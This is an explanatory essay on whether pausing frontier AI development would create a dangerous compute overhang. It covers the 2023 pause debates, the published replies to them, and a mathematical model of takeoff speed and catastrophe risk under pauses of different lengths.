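# The argument that pausing AI development builds a dangerous overhang

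## What the overhang argument against a pause says

A pause on frontier AI development is a rule or agreement that temporarily stops companies from training models more capable than any that exist. Most people who want a pause want it for safety, so that researchers have time to learn how to control the next models before anyone builds them. People who make the overhang argument object to a pause on safety grounds too. They argue that chips, better methods and money would accumulate during the pause, creating an overhang, which is the gap between the capability developers have and the capability they could quickly reach if the restriction went away. Once the pause ended, developers would close that gap in one fast jump, which could be more dangerous than the steady progress they had given up.

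Proposals to slow AI down now come from inside the industry. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of regulatory proposals from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, reports that more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter in the summer of 2026 asking the US government to support work on tools for deliberately pacing AI development. That September, Anthropic's chief executive made a similar case in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), arguing that companies should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing the risks can keep up. Pacing of this kind would slow training without stopping it, and the overhang argument is strongest against a full pause that ends with an abrupt restart.

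### Compute, algorithms and effective compute

Compute is the processing power that developers use to train, test or run AI models. It requires specialized chips, plus the data centers and electricity that keep them running. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, an economic model of AI regulation, Gan (2026) divides a lab's compute among three uses: serving customers (called inference), capability research, and safety research. Capability research includes training stronger models and running experiments to find better methods. All three uses draw on the same chips. This matters for the overhang argument because a lab can keep buying chips during a ban on training, use them to serve customers, and move them to training on the day the ban ends.

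Frontier training is the training of models meant to be more capable than any that exist. Developers have improved these models partly by using more compute and partly through algorithmic progress, or better methods. *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic* describes such progress as training an equally capable model with less compute than before. Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* cites a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a range of 5 to 14 months. At the eight-month rate, efficiency nearly triples each year.

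Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. A lab with four times the chips and algorithms three times as efficient has twelve times the effective compute, so it can train a model that would have taken twelve times the chips with the old algorithms. That model is not necessarily twelve times as capable, because effective compute measures the inputs to training rather than the capability that results.

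### The five premises

Written out in full, the argument has five steps:

1. A pause stops frontier training, but it does not stop chip production, work on algorithms or investment.
2. Chips, better algorithms and money therefore accumulate while the pause lasts.
3. The pause ends, and it ends suddenly.
4. Developers then use the whole accumulation quickly.
5. Fast progress is more dangerous than the same progress spread over time.

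The conclusion needs all five. *Cruxes for overhang*, an analysis by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, gives a shorter test. Under this test, a limit on training leads to rapid progress later only if the limit suddenly ends or someone evades it, and progress can then largely return to where it would have been without the limit.

If a pause also stops chip production, no hardware piles up. Whether it does depends on how governments write the rule, which can be checked in draft treaties and bills. Algorithms are harder to cover than chips. As Carlsmith points out, very few companies make up the supply chain for advanced chips, and large data centers are hard to hide, whereas research on algorithms needs far fewer visible facilities. One country would struggle to confirm that a rival had stopped this research.

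A rule that doesn't restrict chips or algorithms may still slow their progress. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* gives several reasons to expect this. AI is a major market for the graphics processors that train most models, so a ban would cut demand for them. Investors would move their money elsewhere and students would choose other careers, and talent returns more slowly than capital. Carlsmith also expects algorithmic progress to slow, since researchers would have less compute for experiments. These effects would make the later jump smaller but wouldn't remove the overhang. Estimating how much smaller would require measuring how fast methods improve when training runs stop growing, and what happens to chip orders, funding and hiring during a halt. The point about demand is weaker against the pause that AI Futures Project describes, in which companies use all their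 compute to serve customers, because they would still earn money and have a reason to buy chips.

The danger of an overhang depends on how the pause ends. While a pause holds and nobody can evade it, what labs could do without it makes no difference. If it ends in stages, each stage releases only part of what has built up. The danger comes from a sudden end, which AI Impacts says could happen in several ways: the rule expires without being renewed, a court strikes it down, or a government repeals it after a scare about a foreign rival. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* argues, however, that temporary bans tend to get extended, because the coalition that won the ban is still there when it is due to expire and the industry that opposed it has less money and influence than before. The record of past bans and arms treaties is relevant to which view is right, as are draft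 rules for a restart.

A pause can also end because a country cheats. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a companion paper on international agreements, analyzes a pause that both sides respect while installed compute keeps growing. The longer such a pause has lasted, the sooner a country that secretly resumes development reaches the frozen frontier, and the less time its rival has to respond. A long pause of this type therefore needs better monitoring than a short one.

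The overhang argument depends on how fast developers can use the chips that accumulate during a pause. AI Impacts contrasts two simple accounts of what happens next. In one, there is an underlying curve of progress, and labs return to it as soon as they are allowed to. In the other, progress resumes at its old rate, so a two-year pause delays everything by two years and no jump follows. If the second account is right, the argument fails no matter how many new chips have accumulated. AI Impacts thinks the truth is somewhere between the two but doesn't know where, and it gives reasons to doubt a full return to the curve. Labs learn from each training run how to do the next, larger one. AI products also bring in revenue, and AI tools speed up research, so a lab that pauses loses some of that help. Researchers can use mathematical models to work out what follows from each assumption, and the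 history of other technologies to check whether anything like a return to trend has happened before.

The overhang argument also depends on a fast jump in capability after a pause being dangerous. The usual reasons given are that safety researchers get less time with the most advanced models, and society gets less time to adjust to each level of capability before the next arrives. AI Impacts adds that time is worth most close to the end, when researchers have powerful models to study and can see more clearly what they are dealing with. If none of this holds, the jump is harmless and the pause has only delayed development.

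*Against “argument from overhang risk”* splits this step into two claims and disputes only the second. The first is that most progress in alignment (getting models to pursue the goals their developers intend) will come from studying models close to superhuman level. The second is that the rebound will be so fast that researchers end up knowing less about alignment, at the same level of capability, than they would have known without a pause. The essay argues that a pause gives researchers time directly, while the rebound takes time away only as a side effect, so anyone who thinks the rebound takes away more time than the pause gives has to show it.

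Gan finds a more exact condition. Faster progress after a pause adds to the total danger of advancing to stronger models only if the danger per month rises more than in proportion to speed. If it rises just in proportion, going twice as fast doubles the danger per month but halves the number of months, so the total stays the same. A steeper rise seems plausible, since people need some minimum time to notice a problem and fix it, but it is an assumption that seems hard to measure directly. The main evidence available comes from models and scenario studies.

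### A two-year pause in round numbers

An example with invented numbers illustrates the size of the jump described in the argument. In this example, physical compute doubles each year, with or without a pause. Algorithmic efficiency triples each year without a pause. During a two-year pause on frontier training, it either keeps tripling or stands still. Effective compute starts at 1.

| Effective compute open to developers | At the start | After one year | After two years |
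|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | 1 | 6 | 36 |
| Pause, algorithms keep improving | 1 | 6 | 36 |
| Pause, algorithms stand still | 1 | 2 | 4 |

In the two rows with a pause, frontier models stay at 1, and the figures show what developers could use if the pause were lifted. After two years, they have 2 × 2 = 4 times the chips. If algorithms have not improved, the jump is 4 times. If algorithmic efficiency has tripled twice, it is 9 times higher, and the jump is 4 × 9 = 36 times.

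But two years without a pause would also have given a 36-fold gain, so even if nothing is lost, developers only catch up to where they would have been anyway. In the 4-fold case, they only partly catch up. At the normal rate of 6-fold a year, a 4-fold gain takes about nine months, so they recover nine months of the two years and remain about fifteen months behind.

Suppose developers need six months to bring the accumulation into use, and normal growth resumes in the meantime. In the 36-fold case, they make two and a half years' worth of progress in those six months, five times the usual pace. In the 4-fold case, the pace is about two and a half times the usual. In its basic form, the overhang argument is therefore about how fast later progress goes, not about whether a pause leads to more capable AI than the world would otherwise have had by the same date. In Gan's model, which allows for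 a partial return to trend, a lab that pauses also passes through each later level of capability faster than it would have without a pause, but reaches each one later.

In a stronger version of the argument, progress stays faster even after it has caught up with the old trend. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* makes this argument against Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a deal between the United States and China. The deal would halt software progress shortly before AI could take over AI research, while the stock of chips kept growing. If the deal broke down, AI systems would be improving their own successors with far more compute than they would have had at that stage without a deal, so the whole run-up to superintelligence would go faster. This version depends on that feedback loop, which the round numbers leave out, and on the pause coming just before the loop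 starts.

### Four policies called a pause

The blanket claim that slowing AI would create an overhang and so harm safety is "far too strong", according to AI Impacts. Making compute more expensive, for instance, slows progress without leaving a stock of cheap chips for later. Much of the confusion comes from the word "pause", which people use for at least four policies. When the same invented numbers are applied to each policy, the resulting overhangs differ greatly in size.

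| Pause | What keeps growing | Jump if it ends after two years |
|---|---|---|
| On large training runs only | Chips and algorithms | 36-fold |
| On all capability research | Chips | 4-fold |
| On chips as well | Nothing, if the ban on research works; algorithms, if it does not | None, or up to 9-fold |
| With no end date | Depends on which of the above it covers | None while it holds |

A pause on large training runs is the easiest kind to define. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a "Compute Pause Button" that would prevent training runs above agreed safety thresholds. Researchers could still use smaller runs to look for better methods. The overhang argument fits this policy best, though the 36-fold figure is the upper end of the range because it depends on methods improving as fast without large runs as with them.

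A pause on all capability research removes the algorithmic part of the overhang, if inspectors can enforce it. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* starts from such a pause, a five-year worldwide ban on progress in AI capabilities while hardware continues to improve. At one doubling a year, that would leave 32 times the compute. The AI Futures Project's version, in which all compute serves customers, comes close to this, but companies could stockpile training data beforehand, and their engineers could still find cheaper ways to run existing models. A ban on using new algorithms removes less of the overhang than a ban on looking for them. Under Plan A, companies may study new methods but must publish them, and a joint body decides which are too dangerous to use. Forethought notes that the forbidden methods would accumulate too, and anyone who broke the deal could use them.

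Stopping chip production does the most to limit the overhang, and if the ban on research also works, no overhang builds up. Forethought leans towards a mixed policy, which would stop the building of data centers and chip factories but let capability rise slowly through software. This is partly because it keeps options open. A government that has held chips back can allow more later, but one that has let them accumulate would have to destroy valuable property to change course. The drawbacks are that software progress leaks to secret projects more easily than hardware does, and that gains from better algorithms may be harder to make safe than gains from more compute.

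A missing end date concerns how long a pause lasts, so it can be combined with any of the other three. It removes the scheduled restart on which the argument usually relies, but the overhang can still build. Under an open-ended ban on large training runs alone, the overhang would grow every year, and the ban would have to survive changes of government and the temptation to cheat. Carlsmith doubts that countries could keep up a halt for decades, largely because algorithms are so hard to police. He prefers restraint in steps, with developers meeting a safety standard before each new level of capability, so that development need not restart all at once.

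## How the argument was made and answered in the 2023 pause debates

The best-known call for a pause is *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter published in March by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies. The letter called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that month, for at least six months. It said that the pause should include every key developer, that outsiders should be able to check it, and that governments should step in if the labs did not agree quickly. During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety rules strict enough to make any system that followed them safe beyond a reasonable doubt. More than 31,000 people signed, including Elon Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

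The signatories asked for a pause only on large training runs, not on AI development in general. They asked regulators to track large pools of compute but didn't ask for a limit on chip production. They also had no plan for restarting the runs. The pause was to last at least six months, and the safety rules might take much longer to write. In *FLI open letter* (2023), a discussion thread on the AI forum LessWrong, one commenter pointed out that people who doubted such rules existed could still sign, because they could read the letter as a call for an indefinite pause.

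The signatories quoted a February 2023 statement in which OpenAI said that the most advanced developers might at some point agree to limit the growth of compute used for new models. In the same statement, OpenAI argued that reaching human-level AI sooner would probably mean a slower takeoff, because a smaller compute overhang would have built up.

### Objections to a six-month halt

Much of the criticism that spring concerned other problems. One commenter in the LessWrong thread thought OpenAI had a clear lead, which gave it room to slow down later, and that the letter in effect asked it to give up six months of that lead. Another complained that each six-month pause would deprive the world of the knowledge and benefits of better models and bring less ethical competitors closer. Others asked how anyone would enforce a pause on foreign governments. Fortune (2023) noted that the signatories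 wanted a verifiable moratorium but did not explain how to verify it. In *If AI scaling is to be shut down* (2023), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson found it consistent to oppose all scaling until researchers could explain mathematically why an AI was safe, but he had trouble with the letter's reasoning and was confused by what its signatories believed.

These objections are separate from the overhang objection, as two imaginary pauses show. If every country joined a pause on training and nobody cheated, the worries about rivals and enforcement would disappear, but chips would still accumulate and become available for training when the pause ended. If only some countries paused, but they also stopped chip production and research, they would have no overhang. Their rivals would still catch up, though, and their citizens would still lose the benefits of better models.

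In *Pause For Thought* (Alexander, 2023), written that October, Scott Alexander listed compute overhang and the race with China as separate costs of a six-month pause. He expected such a pause to slow algorithmic progress very slightly and hardware progress not at all, leading to a jump in capabilities when it ended. But he also reported that most people expected companies to need more than six months to prepare for their next big training run anyway. If so, the pause would have delayed no runs, and its end would have caused no jump.

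By then, few people defended the six-month pause. The organizers of the debate Alexander was summarizing could not find anyone to argue for it, even though many of the participants had signed the letter.

### Belrose's 16-fold jump

That debate took place in September 2023 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for discussing how to do the most good. Nora Belrose, then head of interpretability at the research group EleutherAI, argued against a pause in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (Belrose, 2023). She expected a pause to raise the risk of catastrophe in three ways. Alignment researchers would have to test their ideas on models no stronger than GPT-4, some development would go underground or move to countries with looser rules, and the end of the pause could set off a sudden rise in capability. The third of these is the overhang argument.

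Belrose feared a sudden rise in capability because she thought alignment works by trial and error. Researchers observe how a model behaves, correct it and look again. When capability rises slowly, they can use well-tested models to help align slightly stronger ones. A sudden rise leaves no time for that, and she thought such a rise accounted for almost all of the catastrophic risk from misaligned AI.

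She based her estimate of the jump on the price-performance of graphics processors, or how much computing a dollar buys, which had doubled every 2.5 years between 2006 and 2021. Most pause proposals did not restrict chip research, and she thought governments would struggle to stop it because so many other products use the same chips. If the trend held, ten years would bring four doublings, a 16-fold gain, and twenty years would bring eight, a 256-fold gain. If governments lifted the pause all at once, developers would get the whole gain immediately.

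The arithmetic is right, but it describes very long pauses. At the same rate, the six-month pause proposed in the open letter would have given developers about 15 percent more computing per dollar, and a two-year pause about 74 percent more. Belrose's own forecast also makes a ten-year pause look unlikely, because she expected only some countries to pause and progress in the others to put growing pressure on the pausing governments to resume. However, her figures count only gains in computing per dollar. They leave out better algorithms, larger budgets and growth in the number of chips installed, which also accumulate during a pause.

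It is also unclear how much a 16-fold gain would increase capability. Belrose argued that takeoff is slow by default because capability follows a power law in compute, with fairly sharply diminishing returns. The same law would apply to the compute released at the end of a pause, so capability would increase by less than compute.

In the comments, one critic argued that any serious pause would be global and indefinite, and that governments would lift it only once the world agreed on a way to make advanced AI safe. The commenter thought many objections unrealistically assumed a fixed time limit, and asked when an international treaty or moratorium had ever had an expiry date. Some have, such as the 1972 SALT I interim agreement limiting American and Soviet missile launchers, which had a five-year term. Still, the 16-fold jump requires governments to hold a pause for a decade and then drop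 it in a day, which few advocates were proposing.

Belrose had anticipated part of this reply. She agreed that a gradual phase-out would reduce the overhang but thought it could not remove it, because the compute that developers could legally use would still grow faster than it would have without a pause. By her figures, after a ten-year pause, price-performance would have to double every 1.25 years during a ten-year phase-out to catch up, which is twice the normal rate but far from a jump. Belrose also doubted that governments would manage an orderly phase-out, because she expected the decision to become a culture war issue with little connection to the state of safety research. Her conclusion therefore depends less on the chip trend than on a political forecast, and others in the debate made a different one. Matthew Barnett, in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023), thought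 people would foresee a jump "almost overnight" and might therefore keep extending the pause or lift it very slowly.

In *Cruxes for overhang*, Zach Stein-Perlman agreed that a pause could create an overhang, but he expected the jump in training compute to be less likely, smaller and less harmful than Belrose did. He doubted that the price of compute limited the largest training runs, since nobody had yet spent a billion dollars on one. If he was right, cheaper chips alone would not cause a jump. He also thought a pause should have a high ceiling. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic. In Stein-Perlman's example, someone would build powerful AI in 2030 with a run of 10³⁰ operations if there were no pause. A ceiling of 10²³, well below GPT-4, would have many of the drawbacks Belrose listed, but a ceiling of 10²⁸ would allow runs 500 times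 larger than GPT-4's. Developers could then reach powerful AI under the ceiling by improving their methods and using more compute to run their models, so the pause would never have to end and training compute would not jump.

Stein-Perlman conceded that nobody knows in advance where that ceiling should be. He suggested starting at about 10²⁶ and doubling the limit every year, so mistakes would do less harm and the accumulated compute would be released in stages. But if developers could otherwise have more than doubled their training runs each year, the gap between what they were allowed to train and what they could train would still grow, and they could close it quickly if a government repealed the rule. Another commenter objected that a developer could get around the limit by training a hundred models of 10²⁸ operations each and linking them into one system, for a total of 10³⁰. A reply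 proposed limiting how many runs near the ceiling each developer could make.

Belrose had also objected that existing models would grow stronger during a pause, because better chips would let them consider more possible answers to each question. Stein-Perlman used the same point against the overhang argument, reasoning that if developers run existing models on new chips as soon as the chips arrive, that part of the gain comes gradually and only training compute builds up.

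Participants also disagreed about how much researchers could learn during a pause. Before OpenAI launched GPT-3 in 2020, alignment researchers had nothing like a general AI system to study, and Belrose thought their theoretical work had achieved very little and may have misled the field. Commenters attributed the poor progress to other causes. Very few people worked on alignment in those years, and they did not know what kind of AI they were preparing for. Both had changed by 2023. One commenter estimated that GPT-4 alone could supply hundreds of doctoral theses, about five years of work. Belrose answered that she expected research during a pause to be considerably worse, though not a return to pure theory. Researchers could test this claim by checking how well alignment methods developed on models of GPT-4's generation work on later ones.

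Some people who worried about AI risk would have accepted an overhang in exchange for other benefits. In *We're not ready* (2023), Holden Karnofsky said, with very low confidence, that he would be hopeful about a ban even if it did nothing to slow chip production or algorithms, because it would show other countries how seriously its backers took the threat. Belrose thought the overhang problem was less acute for a general slowdown than for a pause. But she would not have supported a global pause even if the problem were solved, because she thought the institutions needed to enforce one would raise the risk of permanent global tyranny.

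### The assumptions behind the jump

The most direct reply to the overhang argument, *Against “argument from overhang risk”*, appeared on LessWrong in 2024 but was written in August 2023, a month before the forum debate. The post describes capability on a scale from 0 to 10. Without a pause, AI gains one point in each period. With a pause, it stays at 0 for nine periods and gains all ten points in the tenth. The steady path looks safer because researchers have time with each successive model. The post lists three assumptions behind that conclusion.

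One assumption is that AI becomes dangerous at 10 points, rather than at 7 or 2. If it becomes dangerous at 2, the steady path reaches that level after two periods and the paused path after nine. The pause then gives everyone seven more periods to prepare, although progress after that is much steeper.

Another premise is that researchers learn much more from stronger models, and that lessons from models that are still safe carry over to dangerous ones. The author considers this the most disputed of the three premises but accepts it for the sake of argument, because the case for an overhang seems to fail even if it is true.

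The author disputes the remaining assumption, that developers would gain all ten points in the last period rather than three or four. Progress requires chips, algorithms and what the essay calls supporting infrastructure, which includes tools for large training runs and enough skilled people working together on one problem. A pause would slow all of these by reducing demand and recruitment. Many of the steps also have to happen in sequence, so they might take almost as long after a pause as they would have without one. The author cites the chip shortage of 2023 as evidence. Manufacturers had been cautious about expanding even during a boom, and they would presumably be more cautious if their largest customers bought less.

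A commenter named Logan drew the opposite conclusion and supported it with a calculation. Logan wrote that Nvidia's 4090 graphics card was four times as good at running models as its predecessor, the 3090, and that three more generations during a three-year pause would make chips 64 times better for the same money. Logan assumed that algorithms would improve by the same factor and that the largest developers would be willing to double their spending every year, which adds a factor of eight. The three factors multiply to about 32,000.

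Logan's estimate for chips is far too high. The 3090 and the 4090 came out two years apart, so three generations would take about six years, not three. The table below compares Logan's figures with two slower trends, Belrose's 2.5-year doubling for chips and the estimate by Ho and colleagues that algorithmic progress halves the compute needed every eight months.

| Gain over a three-year pause | Logan's figures | Slower trends |
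|---|---|---|
| Chips | 64-fold | 2.3-fold |
| Algorithms | 64-fold | 23-fold |
| Spending | 8-fold | 8-fold |
| All three together | about 32,000-fold | about 400-fold |

A 400-fold gain would still be very large, but most of it comes from algorithms and spending, and the estimate assumes that both keep growing at full speed while nobody may train a larger model. The essay's author asked Logan whether Nvidia really plans without regard to expected demand, and whether labs would keep raising their budgets through a ten-year pause. Logan answered that Nvidia also sells chips for video games, that demand for running existing models would keep rising, and that physical limits restrict how fast anyone can build factories. If factory construction is the limit, the shortage shows only that supply was slow to catch up, and a pause would give it time to do so. The two explanations lead to different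 predictions about chip orders during a halt in training.

Another commenter agreed with the author about a pause on all AI research, but thought the most anyone could hope for was that governments would stop the largest training runs, which would leave about 90 percent of the overhang problem. This commenter expected research to continue almost as before, because current models already earned money. Companies behind the leaders would also have time to learn what the leaders knew, so more of them would be ready to race when the pause ended. A third commenter thought a pause would deter people from joining the field only if it lasted at least five years and the whole world expected it to continue.

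Finally, the author argued that a pause would greatly reduce researchers' time with powerful models only if developers used up the overhang in a few months, or a year at most. People who want more time with these models often expect the last stretch before superintelligence to be short, perhaps two years. If developers also took two years to use up the overhang, researchers would have as much time with the models as they would have had without a pause. The author thought such a short period unlikely, mainly because of the bottlenecks already described, but offered no measurements.

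This argument works less well against someone who expects the last stretch to be slow, because that person has more time to lose. Belrose, for example, expected each AI system to be only modestly more powerful than the last. The author admits to dismissing very slow takeoffs without argument. Later events have also weakened the claim that skilled people are a bottleneck. According to Amodei, AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it is increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. The more research AI systems can do, the less a lab needs to rebuild its human teams after a pause, and the sooner it could use the chips it had accumulated.

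### Too little to study in 2023

Amodei gave a different reason for rejecting the 2023 proposals. In September 2026, he wrote that pausing or slowing AI had "made little sense" in 2023 because nobody had a good answer for how they would use the extra time. Models then could not act coherently as agents in the world or carry out significant deception, cheating or cyberattacks. He compared studying their alignment risks to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from current models about how to build AI well and what can go wrong, and that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could now greatly reduce the danger.

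Amodei's objection concerns what researchers can do during a pause, whereas the overhang argument concerns what happens when it ends. His objection would have applied in 2023 even to a pause that stopped chip production and ended gradually, because the models would have been just as uninformative. It is closer to Belrose's complaint that researchers would be stuck with GPT-4, and to the proposal Alexander called the surgical pause, in which developers wait until just before AI becomes dangerous to pause.

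Not everyone in 2023 would have accepted Amodei's judgment. Some of Belrose's critics thought researchers could do years of useful work on the models of the time, and one noted that researchers who study the inner workings of models were still struggling with systems the size of GPT-2, released in 2019. That critic also distrusted what Anthropic said on the subject because the company makes money from building stronger models. Amodei also had three years of hindsight that the people deciding whether to sign the letter lacked.

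The two objections also support different timing for a pause. Amodei's objection weakens as models become more informative, so it favors slowing down late. But a late pause comes closer to when AI can take over AI research, which is when Forethought thinks a large stock of unused chips would be most dangerous.

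## Mathematical models of progress after a pause

In the 2023 debates, Belrose and Logan calculated how much computing power would build up during a pause, then assumed developers would get the whole gain when it ended. How much capability would then increase depends on how development restarts. Zach Stein-Perlman's *Cruxes for overhang*, written for AI Impacts, reduces the disagreement to two simple models.

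Let C(t) be the capability a lab would have on date t if nobody had paused. After a two-year pause, a lab that returns to the old curve has capability C(t), and a lab that resumes at its old rate has C(t − 2 years). A lab that pauses alone recovers its lead over rivals in the first model and loses two years of it in the second.

AI Impacts suggests thought experiments for judging which model is closer to the truth. Suppose a lab in 2018 had trained a model with as much compute as GPT-4 used. If that model would have been nearly as good as GPT-4, compute matters most, and a lab that gains access to more chips can improve its models suddenly. If it would have been much worse, GPT-4 depended on methods and experience that developers gained after 2018, and a pause would have kept them from gaining at least some of these. A related question is whether a lab can do a far larger training run than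 any before it without wasting most of the extra compute. Some improvements in algorithms also appear, or become worthwhile, only at larger scale.

Other effects support the second model. Better AI brings a lab more investment and helps it hire and keep researchers, and people who use its products generate data for training. A paused lab forgoes some of this. However, frightening new capabilities could lead governments or companies to hold development back, and a paused lab produces none. AI Impacts expects the effects of better AI to speed up AI progress on balance, which makes a full return to the old curve after a pause less realistic.

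### A lab whose compute keeps growing

Unlike *Cruxes for overhang*, Gan's model of AI regulation has equations, and it yields a definite result for a pause on all capability research during which chips keep accumulating.

The model follows one lab through takeoff. Capability, F, starts at 0, when AI can fully automate software engineering, and ends at 1, when AI outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Compute, K, grows at a constant rate G whatever the lab does:

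K(t) = K₀ · e^(Gt)

In Gan's worked scenario it doubles every six months. The lab spends a share x of it on capability research, and capability rises at the speed

dF/dt = φ(F) · (xK)^ε

The exponent ε is the research elasticity, which measures how much faster research goes with more compute. With ε at one half, a lab needs four times the compute to do research twice as fast. The factor φ(F) measures how much the lab's own models help with research. It rises tenfold between the start and the end of takeoff.

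At full speed, the lab uses half its compute for capability research, 5 percent for safety research and the rest to serve customers. Takeoff then lasts 18 months. Because compute and φ rise together, research ends up 28 times as fast as it began. The lab takes about 15 months to reach the halfway point and three more to finish.

Safety research builds up knowledge, S, at a rate that depends on its share of compute. Each month of research at the usual share removes 8.3 percent of the danger from every later model. Extra compute has diminishing returns, so if the lab moved all its compute into safety research, 20 times the usual share, it would learn only 2.7 times as fast.

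The danger in the model is an irreversible loss of human control over AI, and its chance per month is

λ = [h(F) + k(F) · dF/dt] · e^(−S)

The state hazard, h(F), is the danger per month of having a model of capability F in the world. The step hazard, k(F), is the danger of each step to a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. A lab that takes twice as long to cover the same range of capability doubles the state hazard it accumulates but leaves the total step hazard unchanged. A pause stops the step hazard but not the state hazard, and safety knowledge reduces both.

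Gan describes the scenario's numbers as "judgments, not estimates". The 18 months and the 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed come from the AI Futures Project. The Project also judged that this chance would fall to 40 percent if governments capped each company's risk, as estimated by outside assessors. Gan treats that system as a one-year pause and uses the 40 percent figure to set how productive safety research is. The growth of compute, the elasticity and the split between the two hazards are Gan's own assumptions. Gan also assumes that three quarters of the danger falls in the upper half of the capability range, which the lab, at full speed, crosses in the last three months. Gan also cites much lower figures from others, a 2022 forecast of 25 percent for an AI takeover by 2100 and surveys of AI researchers with medians between 5 and 10 percent.

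### How much time a pause costs

The length of takeoff after a pause follows from the capability equation. Dividing it by φ(F) separates the research a lab needs from the research it does:

dF/φ(F) = (xK)^ε dt

The left side is the research needed for the next small gain in capability. It is the same with or without a pause, so the lab must do the same total amount of research either way. At a constant share of compute, the lab's research capacity grows at the rate γ = εG. The research it does by date t is therefore proportional to e^(γt) − 1. If it pauses at date z for δ months, it misses an amount proportional to

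C = e^(γ(z+δ)) − e^(γz)

and must make this up later. If it would have reached some level of capability at date t₀ without the pause, it reaches that level at date t₁ with the pause, where

e^(γt₁) = e^(γt₀) + C

In the scenario, compute doubles every six months and the elasticity is one half, so research capacity doubles every 12 months and e^(γt) equals 2^(t/12). Without a pause, the lab finishes at month 18, when this value is 2^1.5, or 2.83. A 12-month pause at the start forgoes 2 − 1 = 1 unit of progress on this scale, so the lab finishes when 2^(t/12) reaches 2.83 + 1 = 3.83, at about month 23.2. This calculated date agrees with the 5.2-month delay that Gan reports. After the restart, the lab does in about 11 months the work that would have taken 18 months without a pause.

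The same formula gives the results for other pauses at the start of takeoff:

| Length of pause (months) | Takeoff ends (month) | Months from restart to end | Final delay (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.0 | 18.0 | 0 |
| 6 | 20.4 | 14.4 | 2.4 |
| 12 | 23.2 | 11.2 | 5.2 |
| 24 | 30.5 | 6.5 | 12.5 |
| 36 | 39.6 | 3.6 | 21.6 |
| 60 | 61.0 | 1.0 | 43.0 |

The table supports part of the overhang argument. After a five-year pause, the lab would complete takeoff in about a month, but it would still finish three and a half years later than without a pause.

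Both of Stein-Perlman's models are limiting cases of this formula. If research capacity does not grow during the pause, the delay equals the pause, as in the second model. The faster capacity grows, the closer the lab finishes to its original date. If full-speed takeoff still lasts 18 months and the pause lasts 12, the final delay rises to 7.6 months with an elasticity of one quarter and falls to 2.8 months with an elasticity of 1.

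A pause late in takeoff delays the end more than an early one, because the lab has less work left in which to make up time. If the lab stops for a year at month 15, it then does the remaining work in 1.6 months instead of three. It finishes at about month 28.6, which is 10.6 months later than it would have without the pause.

A lab that slows down without stopping also recovers some of the lost time. In the model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), halving the share of compute used for capability research extends takeoff only from 18 to 22.1 months, because the slower lab has more chips by the time it reaches each later level.

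Three of the model's simplifying assumptions affect how fast the lab catches up. One is that chip purchases continue at the old pace throughout the pause, although a ban might reduce demand. Another is that the lab puts half of its enlarged stock of chips into research on the first day after the pause, with no time lost to rebuilding teams or learning to manage larger runs. These two assumptions probably make the catch-up in the model too fast. The third is that nobody improves algorithms during the pause, which makes the catch-up too slow for any pause that lets this research continue. A ban on large training runs alone, for example, would leave a larger overhang than the one in the model.

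### Why an early pause can lower the danger

Gan tests whether this rapid catch-up makes the pause more dangerous by assuming that safety research achieves nothing and adjusting the two hazards so that full speed still carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under these assumptions, a 12-month pause at the start of takeoff lowers that chance by 4.72 percentage points, to about 70 percent.

In this case, nobody learns anything during the pause, so the whole benefit comes from the compute that accumulates. The pause keeps the world with the first model for an extra year, at a state hazard of 0.00235 a month, compared with 0.598 a month for the last model, about 250 times as high. After the pause, the lab moves through the dangerous later models faster than it would have otherwise, so each of them spends less time as the most advanced model.

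Gan adds up the hazard over all the months of takeoff. A total of H gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−H), so 75 percent corresponds to a total of 1.386. The change caused by a pause is

ΔH = (hazard while waiting) − (state hazard avoided after the restart)

For the early pause, waiting adds 12 × 0.00235, or about 0.028, and faster progress afterwards removes 0.201. The step hazard does not affect the comparison, because the lab takes the same steps either way and each step is equally dangerous at any speed.

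The hazard that a pause avoids after the restart depends little on when the pause begins, but the hazard during the pause rises with the capability of the lab's model. The two hazards are equal if the pause starts at month 12.8, and any later pause raises the overall danger. A 12-month pause starting at month 15 raises the probability of catastrophe by 7.73 percentage points, because the world spends a year with a model that the lab would otherwise have replaced within weeks.

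This result depends on how steeply danger rises with capability. If every model were equally dangerous, any pause would raise the total danger by delaying the end of takeoff. The calculation also counts danger only until takeoff ends, assuming that the final AI, if people still control it, can help align its successors. The benefit is smaller when takeoff is slow. If takeoff at full speed takes 36 months, the early pause lowers the chance of catastrophe by 2.30 points, but a pause can start as late as month 30 without raising that chance.

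### When danger rises faster than speed

The 4.72-point fall depends on the assumption that step hazard per month rises in exact proportion to speed. Gan warns that fast catch-up could add to the danger if the hazard rose more steeply, and credits this point to the 2026 version of a paper by the economists Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner.

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) compares developing a new technology to running an experiment that might end in catastrophe. If the danger of each experiment does not depend on how many others are under way, running them sooner or closer together does not change the total danger. In their January 2025 slides, Trammell and Aschenbrenner make the danger per month proportional to speed raised to a power ζ. When ζ is 1, speed has no direct effect on the total danger, as in Gan's model. When ζ is above 1, running experiments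 at the same time is more dangerous than running them one after another.

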